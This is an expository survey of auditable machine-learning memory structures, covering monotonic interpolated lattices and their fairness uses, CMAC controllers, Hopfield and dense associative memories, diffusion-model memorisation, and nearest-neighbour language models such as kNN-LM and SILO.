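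Training has to preserve the order of the stored values. Each training step adjusts them to reduce the error on some examples, which may put two neighbours in the wrong order. If a step would change 0.5 and 0.9 to 0.8 and 0.7, the closest values in an acceptable order are 0.75 and 0.75. Finding the closest acceptable values for a whole grid is slow, so Gupta and colleagues use a shortcut. They stop the adjustment when two neighbours become equal, then continue only with the part that keeps them in order. An auditor doesn't need to trust the training procedure, because they can check whether the trend holds by comparing neighbouring values in the finished table.

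As with any interpolated table, neither guarantee does much to ensure accuracy between the stored points. Even if all four stored scores are right and the true score rises with both inputs, the true score at (0.5, 0.25) could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. A finer grid would narrow this range only if its stored values were right, and a corner with few training examples nearby may hold a poor estimate.

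### Experiments at Google

Gupta and colleagues at Google tested their tables on problems where engineers expected particular trends. They compared the tables with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a number and adds the results, and with a random forest, which combines many decision trees and does not guarantee the expected trends.

| Task | Inputs (with a required trend) | Grid points | Linear model | Random forest | Interpolated table |
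|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether two listings describe the same business | 9 (7) | 1,728 | 66.6% | 81.2% | 81.9% |
| Decide whether an advertisement matches a search | 5 (5) | 32 | 77.2% | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| Decide whether to show an element on a web page | 16 (15) | 65,536 | 54.6% | 61.3% | 63.0% |

The required trends did not make the tables less accurate than the forests. In the business task, removing the trends lowered accuracy from 81.9% to 81.4%, probably because they had kept the table from fitting noise in the training set, which had only 8,000 examples.

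Another experiment ranked YouTube videos using 12 inputs, 531,441 grid points and up to 400 million training pairs. Each pair contained a video that the user preferred from a list of suggestions and one that the user passed over. On held-out pairs, the table without required trends was about half a percentage point more accurate. But in live use, tables with the trends did better on measures of user engagement, though Gupta and colleagues give no figures. They attribute the reversal to the data, explaining that users can click only on videos the old system suggested, so training without the required trends fit those videos more closely but made the table less accurate on the rest.

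Someone must know the right trend before training. A video with many views is usually a good suggestion, but it becomes a worse one once most people who might like it have seen it. A table that must always rise with views can't represent that decline. Similarly, a used car loses value with age until it becomes a classic. Gupta and colleagues also warn against inferring a trend's direction from a simple linear fit, because correlated inputs can give the fit the wrong sign.

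The designer can keep the grid small by passing each input through its own one-dimensional table, called a calibrator, which stretches or compresses the input's scale. For the advertisement task, the grid's 32 corners and five calibrators of five points each held 57 numbers in total. The best grid without calibrators used 1,024 numbers and was slightly less accurate. An auditor can read all 57 numbers, and each grid value is the output at a known combination of calibrated inputs.

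The numbers in the table come from a fit to all the training data, so an auditor can trace an output to the corners of its cell but not to particular examples. Changing the number at one grid point affects only the cells that touch it. If the grid has only two points per input, it has a single cell, so the change affects nearly every output.

### More inputs than one grid can hold

The number of corners doubles with every added input. Twenty inputs need about a million corners, and Gupta and colleagues put the practical limit not much higher. To reduce computing time, they average only 21 corners, chosen by sorting the inputs by size. This takes 750 nanoseconds instead of about 12 milliseconds and keeps the range and trend guarantees, but it doesn't reduce storage.

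Deep lattice networks, described by You, Ding and colleagues (2017) in *Deep Lattice Networks and Partial Monotonic Functions*, use many small grids instead. They alternate layers of calibrators, small lattices and weighted sums. For inputs with a required trend, the weights in the sums can't be negative and the stored values must be in order. Each layer then preserves the trend, so the whole network does too. The output is still bounded because the last layer works on numbers between 0 and 1.

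One test used census data with 90 inputs to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000. A single lattice would have needed 2^90 corners, or about 10^27, but the network stored only 40,549 numbers. It classified 86.08% of the test cases correctly, compared with 85.87% for an earlier method with a single layer of small lattices. In another test, the developers trained both methods on US data and tested them on data from 20 other countries. The network scored 72.48% and the earlier method 72.01%.

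These gains are small, and the deep network is considerably harder to read. To predict ratings of search results, it used 81,601 numbers where the earlier method used 1,980, and reduced the squared error by only about 0.1%. An auditor can no longer read the entries in a middle layer as outputs at known inputs, but can still verify the trend by checking the signs and the order of the numbers.

### Trends as fairness rules

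Some required trends express a rule about how to treat people. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, trained models to predict whether law students would pass the bar exam from their undergraduate grades and admission-test scores. For two students with a test score of 15, an ordinary neural network rated the one with a grade average of 2.7 above the one with 3.5. The training set had 19,064 students, but few of them had such combinations of grades and scores.

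Wang and Gupta's alternative added the outputs of two one-dimensional tables with 20 points each, trained so that neither table ever decreases. Higher grades or a higher test score could therefore never lower the prediction. The model was right for 94.97% of the test students, compared with 94.89% for the neural network, a difference of about four students.

Wang and Gupta also used records of 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card customers to predict who would default. Without constraints, the model predicted a lower risk of default for customers five or six months behind on payments than for those two or three months behind. Only 122 customers in the training data were three or more months behind, and the model had fit their noisy averages. With all 24 inputs and six required trends, test accuracy fell from 82.02% to 80.86%. They attribute this to chance because training accuracy hardly changed,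 but the drop is about 70 of 6,000 test customers, and they don't report repeating the test with other random splits.

A required trend applies only between people who are identical in every other input, so it doesn't guarantee equal averages between groups. Suppose a college gives a score of 0.8 to students with many hours of extracurricular activities and 0.2 to the rest, whether their school is rich or poor. If three quarters of students at rich schools have many hours but only a quarter at poor schools do, the average score is 0.65 for rich schools and 0.35 for poor ones. Wang and Gupta prove a limit on such gaps. If no number of hours is more than C times as common at rich schools as at poor ones, and students at poor schools score at least as high as students at rich schools who have the same hours, the rich schools' average is at most C times the poor schools'. Here C is 3, so the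 limit is 1.05, which adds no constraint if scores can't exceed 1.

As with Kresse and colleagues' fairness proofs, the model can still disadvantage a group through another input, and some inputs, such as postcodes, have no natural order for a trend to follow. Not every trend is a fair rule, either. The census model by You and colleagues had to follow the gender wage gap, which may help predict existing incomes but would be a strange rule for setting pay.

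### Overlapping cells in robot control

An older kind of numerical table adds stored values instead of averaging them. James Albus proposed the Cerebellar Model Articulation Controller, or CMAC, in 1975 for robot control. It covers the input range with several grids, each shifted slightly from the others. An input falls into one cell of each grid, and the output is the sum of the numbers stored in those cells.

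Suppose four grids have cells four units wide, each grid is shifted by one unit from the last, and every cell initially stores 0. The output is the sum of the values in the cells that contain the input. The input 5 falls into the cells 4–8, 5–9, 2–6 and 3–7, where each cell includes its lower end but not its upper end. If the correct output is 8, training can add 2 to each of these cells. The input 6 shares three of them, so its output becomes 6. The outputs for 7 and 8 become 4 and 2, and the output for 9 remains 0. Training at one point therefore generalises to nearby inputs and leaves distant ones unchanged, although the output changes in steps.

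With many inputs, the grids have too many cells to store, so designers often hash them into a smaller memory. If a collision puts the cells 4–8 and 40–44 in the same memory location, training at 5 also adds 2 to the output for 41, and later training at 41 may undo part of what the controller learned at 5. Locality then holds only for inputs whose cells share no memory location with the edited ones. The output is still bounded, because a sum of four stored numbers can't exceed four times the largest number in memory.

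### Other ways to guarantee a trend

Lattices are still in use. Companies have deployed them in ranking systems, according to *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026). *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* (2025) applies them to cumulative probabilities. The trend is certain there, because the probability that demand stays below 200 units can't be smaller than the probability that it stays below 100. *Isotonic Layer* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, gives the same guarantee for a single input by storing the increase from each step to the next and replacing any negative increase with zero.

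An ordinary neural network can also guarantee a trend if none of its weights is negative and each unit's output rises with its input. But if it uses ReLU units, which output 0 for negative numbers and leave positive ones unchanged, it can represent only curves that never bend downwards. Units that level off at both ends avoid this restriction but are harder to train. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) proves that four layers can approximate any monotonic function if successive layers level off on alternate sides. The paper's network did better than a deep lattice network on all five datasets tested, with 94% accuracy against 86% on heart disease and 65.4% against 65.1% on loan defaults.

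Sartor and colleagues' network can continue a trend beyond its training data, which they consider an advantage for forecasting. But its output then has no upper limit, whereas a lattice's output stays within the range of its stored values. A lender who needs a maximum interest rate would have to cap the network's output separately.

Other methods keep the network's design and add a penalty during training whenever the output moves the wrong way. *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (2019) proposes such a penalty partly because large lattices take a lot of computing resources. Developers usually apply the penalty only at the training examples, so the trend may fail elsewhere. In the experiments of *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026), penalty training left small violations. The paper's own training method left none on a dense grid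 of test points in any of ten runs, and it fitted the data more closely than a network of Sartor and colleagues' type. A clean result on a dense grid is strong evidence but doesn't prove that the trend holds between the points, whereas checking the grid points of a lattice does prove it.

Developers can instead prove the trend after training. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) divides a network into two-layer pieces and verifies each one. If every piece passes, the trend holds everywhere, but a network with the right overall trend may still fail because one of its pieces lacks that trend. Sartor and colleagues say such checks can require a prohibitive amount of computation.

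*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) uses trends to prove that a system will stay safe over time. The method applies to systems where a higher state now never leads to a lower state later. Some traffic networks behave this way, since extra cars on one road don't leave fewer cars on any road later. The method also requires that any state above an unsafe state is unsafe too.

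The method trains a monotonic network to give low values to starting states and high values to unsafe ones, with a level in between that the system can never cross from below. To check a box of traffic states, a program can test its highest corner. If the next state from that corner stays below the level, so does the next state from every other point in the box. Alavi and colleagues certified a traffic network with 1,000 variables and a network of oscillators with 13,659. Under certain assumptions about how the program divides the states, the number of simulator runs grows in proportion to the number of variables instead of doubling with each one. The procedure may end without finding a proof, and any proof it finds depends on the real system having the assumed trend, which the method doesn't test.

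## Hopfield networks and recall from partial patterns

In a CMAC controller, nearby inputs share some of their stored numbers. A Hopfield network stores every pattern in the same set of numbers, so it has no separate entries, but it can still complete a pattern from a fragment. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) gives the example of a reference to a 1941 physics article by Kramers and Wannier. A content-addressable memory might retrieve the whole reference from "& Wannier, (1941)", and an ideal one would retrieve it even with the misspelling "Vannier".

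### Storing and recalling one pattern

The network consists of units that each have the value +1 or −1. (Hopfield used 1 and 0, but the later convention makes the arithmetic simpler.) Every pair of units has a weight, which starts at zero. To store a pattern x, the program multiplies the values of the two units in each pair and adds the product to that pair's weight. After several patterns, the weight between units i and j is

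w_ij = Σ x_i · x_j,

where the sum runs over the stored patterns.

To recall a pattern, the program sets the units to the query and then updates them one at a time in random order. For each unit, it multiplies every other unit's value by the weight that connects the two, and adds the results. The unit becomes +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative, and keeps its value if the sum is zero. When no unit changes any more, the network is in a stable state, which is the output.

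Suppose a network of four units stores (+,+,−,−). The weight is +1 between units 1 and 2 and between units 3 and 4, and −1 for the other four pairs. If the query is (+,−,−,−), unit 2 is wrong. The weighted sum of the other units' values is (+1)(+1) + (−1)(−1) + (−1)(−1) = 3, so unit 2 becomes +1. The sums for the other three units already have the right sign, so the network recovers the stored pattern whichever unit it updates first.

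But the reversed pattern (−,−,+,+) is stable too. Unit 1's sum is (+1)(−1) + (−1)(+1) + (−1)(+1) = −3, so it stays at −1, and the other units also keep their values. Reversing both units in a pair leaves their product unchanged, so storing either pattern produces the same weights. A network that stores one pattern can therefore also return its reverse, which was never stored. Of the 16 possible queries, five lead to the stored pattern and five to the reversed one. The other six match the stored pattern in two units, and which of the two patterns they reach depends on the order in which the units are updated.

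The network always settles because of a quantity called the energy:

E = −½ Σ w_ij · x_i · x_j,

where the sum counts each pair twice. In the example, the energy is −6 for the stored pattern and its mirror image, 0 when one unit is wrong and 2 when two are wrong. When a unit changes, the energy changes by minus the unit's sum times the change in its value. The new value has the same sign as the sum, so the energy can never rise. The network has finitely many states and every change lowers the energy, so the changes must stop. This proof needs the same weight in both directions between two units, and one update at a time. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, notes that a network can oscillate if all units update at once.

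The proof guarantees a stable output for every query, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone stored that output.

### How many patterns fit

When a network holds several patterns, each unit's sum contains a contribution from the pattern it should recall and interference from all the others. For ten random patterns in 100 units, Hopfield calculated that each unit had a 0.9% chance of being wrong. That gives a 40% chance that all 100 are right, though in his simulations about 60% of the patterns had no errors. With 15 patterns, about half settled into states with fewer than five errors, and the rest settled into quite different states. He concluded that a network of N units can hold about 0.15N patterns before recall becomes seriously unreliable.

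Later capacity results can look inconsistent because some are for approximate recall and others are for exact recall. In *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985) used methods from the physics of disordered magnets to calculate the limit for approximate recall. When a network of N units stores up to 0.138N patterns, it has a stable state near each pattern, with at most about 1.5% of the units wrong. Their calculation is not a rigorous proof, and they say the true limit may be slightly higher. *The capacity of the Hopfield associative memory* (1987) gives rigorous limits for exact recall.

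| What the network must recall | Maximum number of patterns | With 1,000 units | With 1,000,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pattern approximately | 0.138N | 138 | 138,000 |
| Most patterns exactly | N/(2 ln N) | 72 | 36,000 |
| Every pattern exactly | N/(4 ln N) | 36 | 18,000 |

In a network of 1,000 units, an error rate of 1.5% means 15 wrong units, which might be acceptable in a picture but not in a bank account number. Exact recall gets relatively harder as the network grows, because a larger pattern has more units that could be wrong. The formulas describe very large networks, so the figures for 1,000 units are approximate.

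A memory should also repair damaged queries. In a network of 30 units storing five patterns, Hopfield found that queries with up to five wrong units reached the nearest stored pattern more than 90% of the time. With 12 wrong units, this fell to 20%. Komlos and Paturi (1988), in *Convergence Results in an Associative Memory Model*, proved that a large network of N units storing fewer than N/(4 ln N) patterns can correct a number of errors proportional to N, whichever units are wrong. An auditor would value this result because it also covers errors chosen to mislead the network.

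All these results assume random, unrelated patterns. Real data contain many near-duplicates, which interfere much more. Hopfield stored eight patterns in 100 units and made two of them similar. When the two differed in 30 units, both were usually stable. At 20 units they were usually distinct but shifted, and at ten they often merged into one. Pham describes a 1988 result by Elizabeth Gardner that a better choice of weights can increase capacity to 2N unrelated patterns, but designers then have to find those weights instead of adding products.

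### Stable states that nobody stored

Stable states other than the stored patterns are called spurious states. When Hopfield started the 30-unit network from random states, about 85% of the runs ended at one of the five patterns or its mirror image. Another 5% ended very near one of these, and 10% ended in stable states "of no obvious meaning". By symmetry, presumably about half of the 85% ended at mirror images.

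Many spurious states are mixtures of several stored patterns. In the simplest kind, each unit takes the value it has in at least two of three patterns. If the patterns are random, the mixture agrees with each of them in about three quarters of the units. Amit and colleagues found that these three-way mixtures are stable when a network of N units holds fewer than about 0.03N patterns. A network of 1,000 units with 20 patterns is below that limit. There are 1,140 ways to choose three of the 20, and each of the three can appear either as stored or with every unit flipped, so the network could have about 9,000 such mixtures.

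Mixtures disappear as the network fills up, but other spurious states that resemble no stored pattern remain. When a network of N neurons stores between 0.051N and 0.138N patterns, these states have lower energy than the stored patterns, so low energy is not evidence that an output is a stored pattern.

When a Hopfield network of N neurons stores more than 0.138N random patterns, it can no longer recall any of them. Adding an entry to a lookup table leaves earlier entries intact, but storing a new pattern in a Hopfield network changes every weight. Hopfield suggested limiting each weight to the range from −3 to 3. The network then keeps working, but new patterns gradually erase the oldest ones without anyone choosing to delete them.

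If the weights have no such limit, the keeper can delete a known pattern exactly by subtracting its products, much as WiSARD's keeper can subtract an image's counts. The deletion may change other outputs, usually for the better because it reduces interference. The keeper can't tell from the weights which patterns were stored, so a separate list is needed.

With such a list, a program can also compare each output with the stored patterns and return only those that match. This restores a closed output set, though a mistaken query can still lead to the wrong stored pattern. Hopfield described a miss rule inside the network. If the threshold that a unit's sum must exceed is raised, queries that don't resemble any memory closely enough often end with every unit at 0. He also proposed "unlearning" spurious states by raising their energy, but Pham notes that this takes a lot of computation and doesn't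 remove them all.

### Memories with more capacity

Pentti Kanerva's sparse distributed memory, developed in the 1980s, spreads each pattern over many locations with fixed random addresses. Suppose addresses have 1,000 bits and the memory has a million locations. To write a pattern, the program finds every location whose address differs from the pattern's address in at most 451 bits, about one location in 1,000. Each location has a counter for every bit of the pattern, and the program adds 1 to the counter for a 1 and subtracts 1 for a 0. To read, it adds up the counters for each bit at all locations near the query and takes the sign of each total. If the original query is within a critical distance of the stored pattern, using each result as the next query brings the results closer to that pattern. Beyond that distance, repeated reading leads away from the pattern. The critical distance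 shrinks as the memory fills up. *The Capacity of the Kanerva Associative Memory is Exponential* (Chou, 1987) shows that with the best settings the number of patterns can grow exponentially with the address length, even if the memory must correct a fixed share of wrong bits. Storing exponentially many patterns also takes exponentially many locations.

Dense associative memories increase capacity by changing the energy. In *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition* (2016), Krotov and Hopfield introduced an energy of the form

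E(x) = −Σ F(overlap of x with pattern μ),

where the sum runs over the stored patterns μ and the overlap is the number of matching units minus the number of mismatches. If F squares the overlap, this is the original Hopfield network, apart from a constant factor. A steeper F gives close matches more influence. Suppose a query of 100 units has an overlap of 80 with the right pattern and about 10 with each unrelated one. Squaring gives 6,400 and 100, so 64 unrelated patterns together weigh as much as the right one. With the fourth power, it takes 4,096.

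*Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020) reviews the resulting capacities. If F raises the overlap to the power n, capacity grows in proportion to N^(n−1). If F is exponential, the network can store 2^(N/2) patterns, or about 10^15 with 100 units. At that limit every stored pattern is stable, but the region around it from which the network can recover it shrinks to nothing. The network can then recognise only a perfect query, so it loses the ability to repair damaged ones, which made associative recall useful.

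The extra capacity also requires extra storage. An ordinary Hopfield network of 100 units has 4,950 weights however many patterns it holds, but the dense energy in the formula requires storing each pattern separately. *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026) notes that an earlier version built from ordinary neural connections had a capacity at most proportional to the number of hidden units, and proposes a design whose capacity grows exponentially with that number. Storing patterns separately helps auditors because they can list the patterns and delete one without changing the others, as in a lookup table, although several patterns may still contribute to an output.

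### The continuous version and its retrieval bound

In *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, Ramsauer and colleagues replaced the +1s and −1s with lists of ordinary numbers, called vectors. To compare two vectors, the program multiplies them number by number and adds the results, which gives their dot product. It turns each stored pattern's dot product with the query into a weight and returns a weighted average of the patterns:

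new x = Σ p_μ · ξ_μ, with p_μ proportional to exp(β · ξ_μ · x).

Here ξ_μ is a stored pattern and β controls how strongly the output is weighted towards the best match. If three patterns have dot products of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 with the query, their weights at β = 1 are 47%, 32% and 21%, and the output is a blend of all three. At β = 20, the best match has a weight of 99.97%.

A short calculation shows how close the output comes to the best match. Suppose its dot product with the query exceeds every other pattern's by at least Δ. Each of the others then has a weight of at most e^(−βΔ). If there are K patterns and none is longer than M, replacing the best match with another pattern moves the output by at most 2M. The distance between the output and the best match is therefore at most

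2M · (K − 1) · e^(−βΔ).

With a million competing patterns of length 1, β = 50 and a lead of 0.5, the bound is about 0.00003. With a lead of 0.1, it is over 13,000, which is too large to be useful because two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart. Similar patterns produce small leads, so the stored patterns have to be well separated. A damaged query needs even more separation, because a query at distance r from its pattern can lose up to 2Mr of the lead.

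The theorem about repeated updates is similar. As *SuperLocalMemory V3* (2026) restates it, the memory converges to a point exponentially close to the nearest stored pattern when the patterns are well separated. Recall is still not exact, because the other patterns always keep a little weight. *History Compression via Language Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the definition of storage behind the capacity theorem. A pattern counts as stored if every query in some region around it converges to a single point in that region, and no two patterns' regions overlap. For patterns of equal norm, the number that can be stored can grow exponentially with the number of entries in each pattern.

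If the patterns are too close together or β is too small, the memory settles on an average instead. Pham describes averages of a few similar patterns and averages of everything stored. For example, a memory that stores 9:00 and 14:00 as a clinic's opening times could return their average, 11:30, which was never stored.

### Why attention does not inherit the guarantee

The same formula appears in the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. In its attention step, the model computes a query vector for a position in the text and takes its dot product with a key vector for each position it can draw on. It turns the dot products into weights and uses them to average the positions' value vectors. According to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), one update of the continuous Hopfield network equals one attention step when β = 1/√d (where d is the number of entries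 in a key) and a further set of learned weights turns the stored patterns into values.

The patterns in the equivalence are vectors that a language model computes anew from each input. They are not a list of facts from training, so the theorem does not show that the model recalls facts reliably. Perfect recall in an attention step would at most mean that the model had copied something accurately from its prompt, including any mistakes there.

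The attention step doesn't ensure enough separation, either. With 64 entries per key, β is 1/8. If the best key's dot product leads each of 1,000 others by 16, its weight is 1/(1 + 1,000 · e^(−2)), or less than 1%, and the output is almost entirely a blend of the rest. Training may produce larger leads where copying is useful, but nothing requires a proof that it did. Blending can also be useful, for instance to combine information from several words.

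A Hopfield network uses the same vectors as keys and values and can repeat the update until the result settles, as Pham points out. A transformer takes one step and returns a separate value vector, so even a sharp match doesn't return the stored pattern itself. The result then passes through many more layers, including feed-forward layers that some researchers interpret as key-value memories, before the model turns it into probabilities for the next word. A guarantee for one attention step therefore doesn't extend to the model's output.

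### Diffusion models as overfilled memories

Recent work reviewed by Pham found that when the stored patterns share a common structure, an overfilled network can form new stable states near examples of the same kind that were never stored. Researchers long treated such spurious states as defects, but these findings suggest that a network that fails to recall its stored patterns might have begun to generalise.

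Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization to Generalization*, looked for this in diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. During training, the developers add noise to real images and train a network to undo it. If the network learned this perfectly for a finite set of training images ξ_μ, it would follow the energy

E(x) = −2s² · log Σ exp(−‖x − ξ_μ‖² / 2s²),

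where s is the standard deviation of the remaining noise. This is the energy of a dense associative memory with β = 1/(2s²). The training images play the part of stored patterns, and removing noise corresponds to recall.

With two training images a distance D apart, this energy has a single lowest point halfway between them as long as the noise level s is at least D/2. Below that level, the point splits in two, and each new point moves towards one of the images as the noise decreases. By the end almost no noise is left, so a perfect network would return only training images. A real model can therefore produce a new image only because its network learned something different from this ideal.

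Pham and colleagues first trained models on points from a circle. With two training points, the model reproduced those points. With nine, stable states appeared that were not in the training data. With 1,000, the low-energy states formed a continuous ring, so the model could produce points all around the circle.

They then used four sets of pictures, showing handwritten digits, clothing, small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and churches. For each set, they trained 38 models on between two images and the whole collection, and had each model generate four times as many images as it had trained on. They classified the results by looking for near-duplicates:

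| Type of generated image | Near-duplicate in the training set | Near-duplicate among the other generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised | Yes | Expected |
| Spurious | No | Yes |
| Generalised | No | No |

The model repeatedly produced one spurious image of a shirt with a single sleeve, although the similar shirts in the training set had two sleeves or none. Such repetition suggests a stable state that attracts many different starting points.

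In all four collections, models with little training data mostly copied it. As the data grew, copying declined, spurious images rose to a peak and fell again, and new, unrepeated images became the most common kind. Larger networks made this transition only with larger training sets, as one would expect if they could store more.

Pham and colleagues also measured how much noise they could add to a generated image before the model failed to restore it. The model could restore memorised images after the most noise, spurious ones after somewhat less, and generalised ones only after very little. This supports the idea that memorised and spurious images lie in hollows of the energy function, and generalised images in nearly flat regions. Measurements of the energy's curvature usually separated memorised from generalised images, but did not clearly separate all three types at every training-set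 size.

Searching for duplicates in this way would have taken too much computation for Stable Diffusion, a much larger image generator, so Pham and colleagues instead examined a few hand-picked images. One apparently spurious example resembled a training image but had a different rug and curtains. These examples show what a spurious state in a large model might look like, but they can't be used to estimate how common such states are.

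The counts also depend on how many images are generated. When Pham and colleagues generated eight times as many images as they had trained on, instead of four times, they found more spurious ones near the peak, because a rare output has more chances to repeat. The counts still rose and then fell. The experiments don't show whether spurious states help cause generalisation or only accompany it. Pham also acknowledges a gap in the theory, since a trained denoising network need not follow the gradient of any energy function.

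*Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) offers a different explanation, based on training time. In its experiments and its analysis of a simplified model, a model generates new images for a long period before it starts to memorise, and this period lengthens as the training set grows. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) suggests that in most practical cases developers stop training long before memorisation would begin, because theory predicts that the time until it begins grows in proportion to the number of training images.

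The two accounts are compatible, since a model could have a limited capacity and also take a long time to fill it. But if training time matters this much, an auditor can't tell from the size of the training set alone whether a model will copy. A model that passes a search for copied images could fail the same search after its developers train it longer on the same data.

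## Language models that consult a store of examples

A language model can keep examples in a store outside its weights and look some up for each word it writes. *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) calls this design a nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM, where k is the number of examples it looks up. The store only helps to choose the next word, unlike an answer bank, which returns a whole approved reply.

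### How the stored examples vote

To build the store, a program runs an ordinary trained language model over a collection of text. At each position, the model turns the preceding words, called the context, into a vector. The program saves that vector as a key and the next word as its value, so a store built from 103 million words of Wikipedia has 103 million entries.

When the system writes, it computes a vector for the current context and finds the k nearest keys. Khandelwal and colleagues used 1,024. Each of these neighbours votes for its stored word, and closer neighbours count for more. If d_i is the squared distance to neighbour i, the store gives word y the probability

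p_store(y) = (sum of e^(−d_i) over neighbours whose word is y) / (sum of e^(−d_i) over all neighbours).

The system then mixes this vote with the model's own prediction:

p(y) = λ · p_store(y) + (1 − λ) · p_model(y),

where λ is the weight of the store.

Suppose the context is "The Louvre is in" and k is 3. Two neighbours at distance 1 have the word "Paris", and one at distance 1.7 has the word "France". Their votes are 0.37, 0.37 and 0.18, so the store gives "Paris" a probability of 0.74/0.92, or about 0.8. If the model gives it 0.4 and λ is 0.25, the result is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5. An auditor can trace 0.2 of this to particular entries, but the other 0.3 comes from the model's weights and can't be traced to a source.

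The store gives zero probability to any word that none of the neighbours contains. A system that used only the store could therefore choose only words that had followed similar contexts, though it could still combine them into sentences that aren't in the store. Mixing in the language model's probabilities removes this limit. If the model gives "London" a probability of 0.1 and has a weight of 0.75 in the mixture, "London" still has a probability of 0.075 when it is absent from the store, so an operator can't ban a word by leaving it out.

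The formula also limits the store's influence. With λ at 0.25, no change to the store can move a word's probability by more than 0.25. Suppose the system always picks the most likely word, and the model gives its first choice a probability of 0.7 and its second 0.2. After mixing, the first has at least 0.525 and the second at most 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.4, so the system picks the first whatever the store contains. In general, the store can't overturn the model's first choice if it leads the second by more than λ/(1 − λ), which is one third here. A lead that large protects a correct first choice from bad entries, but it also prevents good entries from correcting a wrong one.

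### Better prediction of the next word

Researchers usually judge these systems by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the words that actually follow, so lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. For a single word, perplexity is one divided by the probability the model gave that word. If the next word is "Paris", raising its probability from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers the perplexity from 2.5 to 2.

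Khandelwal and colleagues compared the same type of model with and without a store:

| Text to predict | Text used to train the model | Text in the store | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, standard test set | 103 million words of Wikipedia | None | 18.65 |
| Wikipedia, standard test set | 103 million words of Wikipedia | The same text | 16.12 |
| Wikipedia, larger collection | 100 million tokens | None | 19.59 |
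| Wikipedia, larger collection | 100 million tokens | 3 billion tokens | 13.73 |
| Wikipedia, larger collection | 3 billion tokens | None | 15.17 |
| Books | Wikipedia | None | 34.84 |
| Books | Wikipedia | Books | 20.47 |
| Books | Books | None | 11.89 |

In the larger Wikipedia test, storing 3 billion tokens worked better than training on them. On books, the store greatly improved a model trained on Wikipedia, but training on books worked better still. The best weight for the store was 0.25 when the model was trained on the same kind of text and 0.65 when it was not.

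The first two rows are more surprising, because the store contained only text on which the model had already trained. Khandelwal and colleagues tested whether the store helped because the model had not memorised enough of that text. They trained another model until it predicted every word of the training text, then mixed its predictions with the original model's. This lowered perplexity by only 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the store. They concluded that a model learns to recognise similar contexts more easily than it learns to predict the next word.

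They also suggested that the store helps most with rare patterns such as names and facts. In one of their examples, the word to predict is "Carmen", which follows "Bizet's" in a sentence about a singer. The model gave "Carmen" a probability of 0.167, and the store gave it 0.624. More than half of the store's probability came from a passage about operas that Mahler brought to a theatre. An auditor could read that passage and see why it was relevant.

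Khandelwal and colleagues chose such examples from cases where the store did much better than the model. Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, measured the effect on rare words systematically and found no improvement, with the gains mainly in common words. One possible reason is that a rare word has few entries in the store. If none of them is among the nearest neighbours, the mixing formula cuts the word's original probability by a quarter when λ is 0.25.

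Part of the gain doesn't require stored examples. Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, replaced the store with a second trained output layer. The new layer took the context vector from the same point inside the model as the store, but held only one vector for each word in the vocabulary, so it was about 5,000 times smaller. The store had lowered perplexity from 21.75 to about 19.1, and the extra layer lowered it to 20.35, roughly half as much. Xu and colleagues also found that an approximate search for neighbours gave better predictions than an exact one, perhaps because small errors in the search kept the system from following individual examples too closely.

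*On Retrieval Augmentation and the Limitations of Language Model Training* (2023) proposes another explanation. Training sentences often include more detail than a fact requires, and a model trained on them may fail to produce the fact when the extra detail is missing. Experiments with an artificial dataset called Macondo support this, but they don't show how much of the store's benefit in ordinary text has the same cause.

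### SILO and what deletion guarantees

Because the store is separate from the weights, its operator can add or delete text without retraining the model. In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) used this to separate text by legal risk. For their main experiments, they trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on public-domain text and permissively licensed software. They put riskier text, such as copyrighted books, news and private emails, only in the store.

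They compared SILO with Pythia, a model of similar size trained mostly on text without such licences. The table shows perplexity on some of the eight kinds of text they tested and the average across all eight.

| Text | SILO without a store | SILO with a store | Pythia without a store |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 23.3 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
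| Books | 19.3 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| Average of all eight | 19.0 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

The store closed 91% of the average gap, but mainly because SILO did far better than Pythia on a few kinds of text. SILO remained well behind on books and Wikipedia. The comparison also favoured SILO, because Min and colleagues built it a separate store of up to a billion entries for each test, from the same kind of text as the test, and gave Pythia none. When they gave Pythia a store too, it did better than SILO.

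Min and colleagues also tried adding retrieved passages to the prompt instead of using stored words as votes. This lowered the average perplexity only to 16.9. The model had trained on very different text and predicted poorly even with a relevant passage in the prompt, but its context vectors still worked fairly well for finding similar examples.

In a test of deletion, SILO predicted each of the seven Harry Potter books. With the other six in the store, the average perplexity was 12.9. Removing those six raised it to 16.5, close to the 17.4 of the model with no store. The deletion therefore cancelled about four fifths of the store's benefit.

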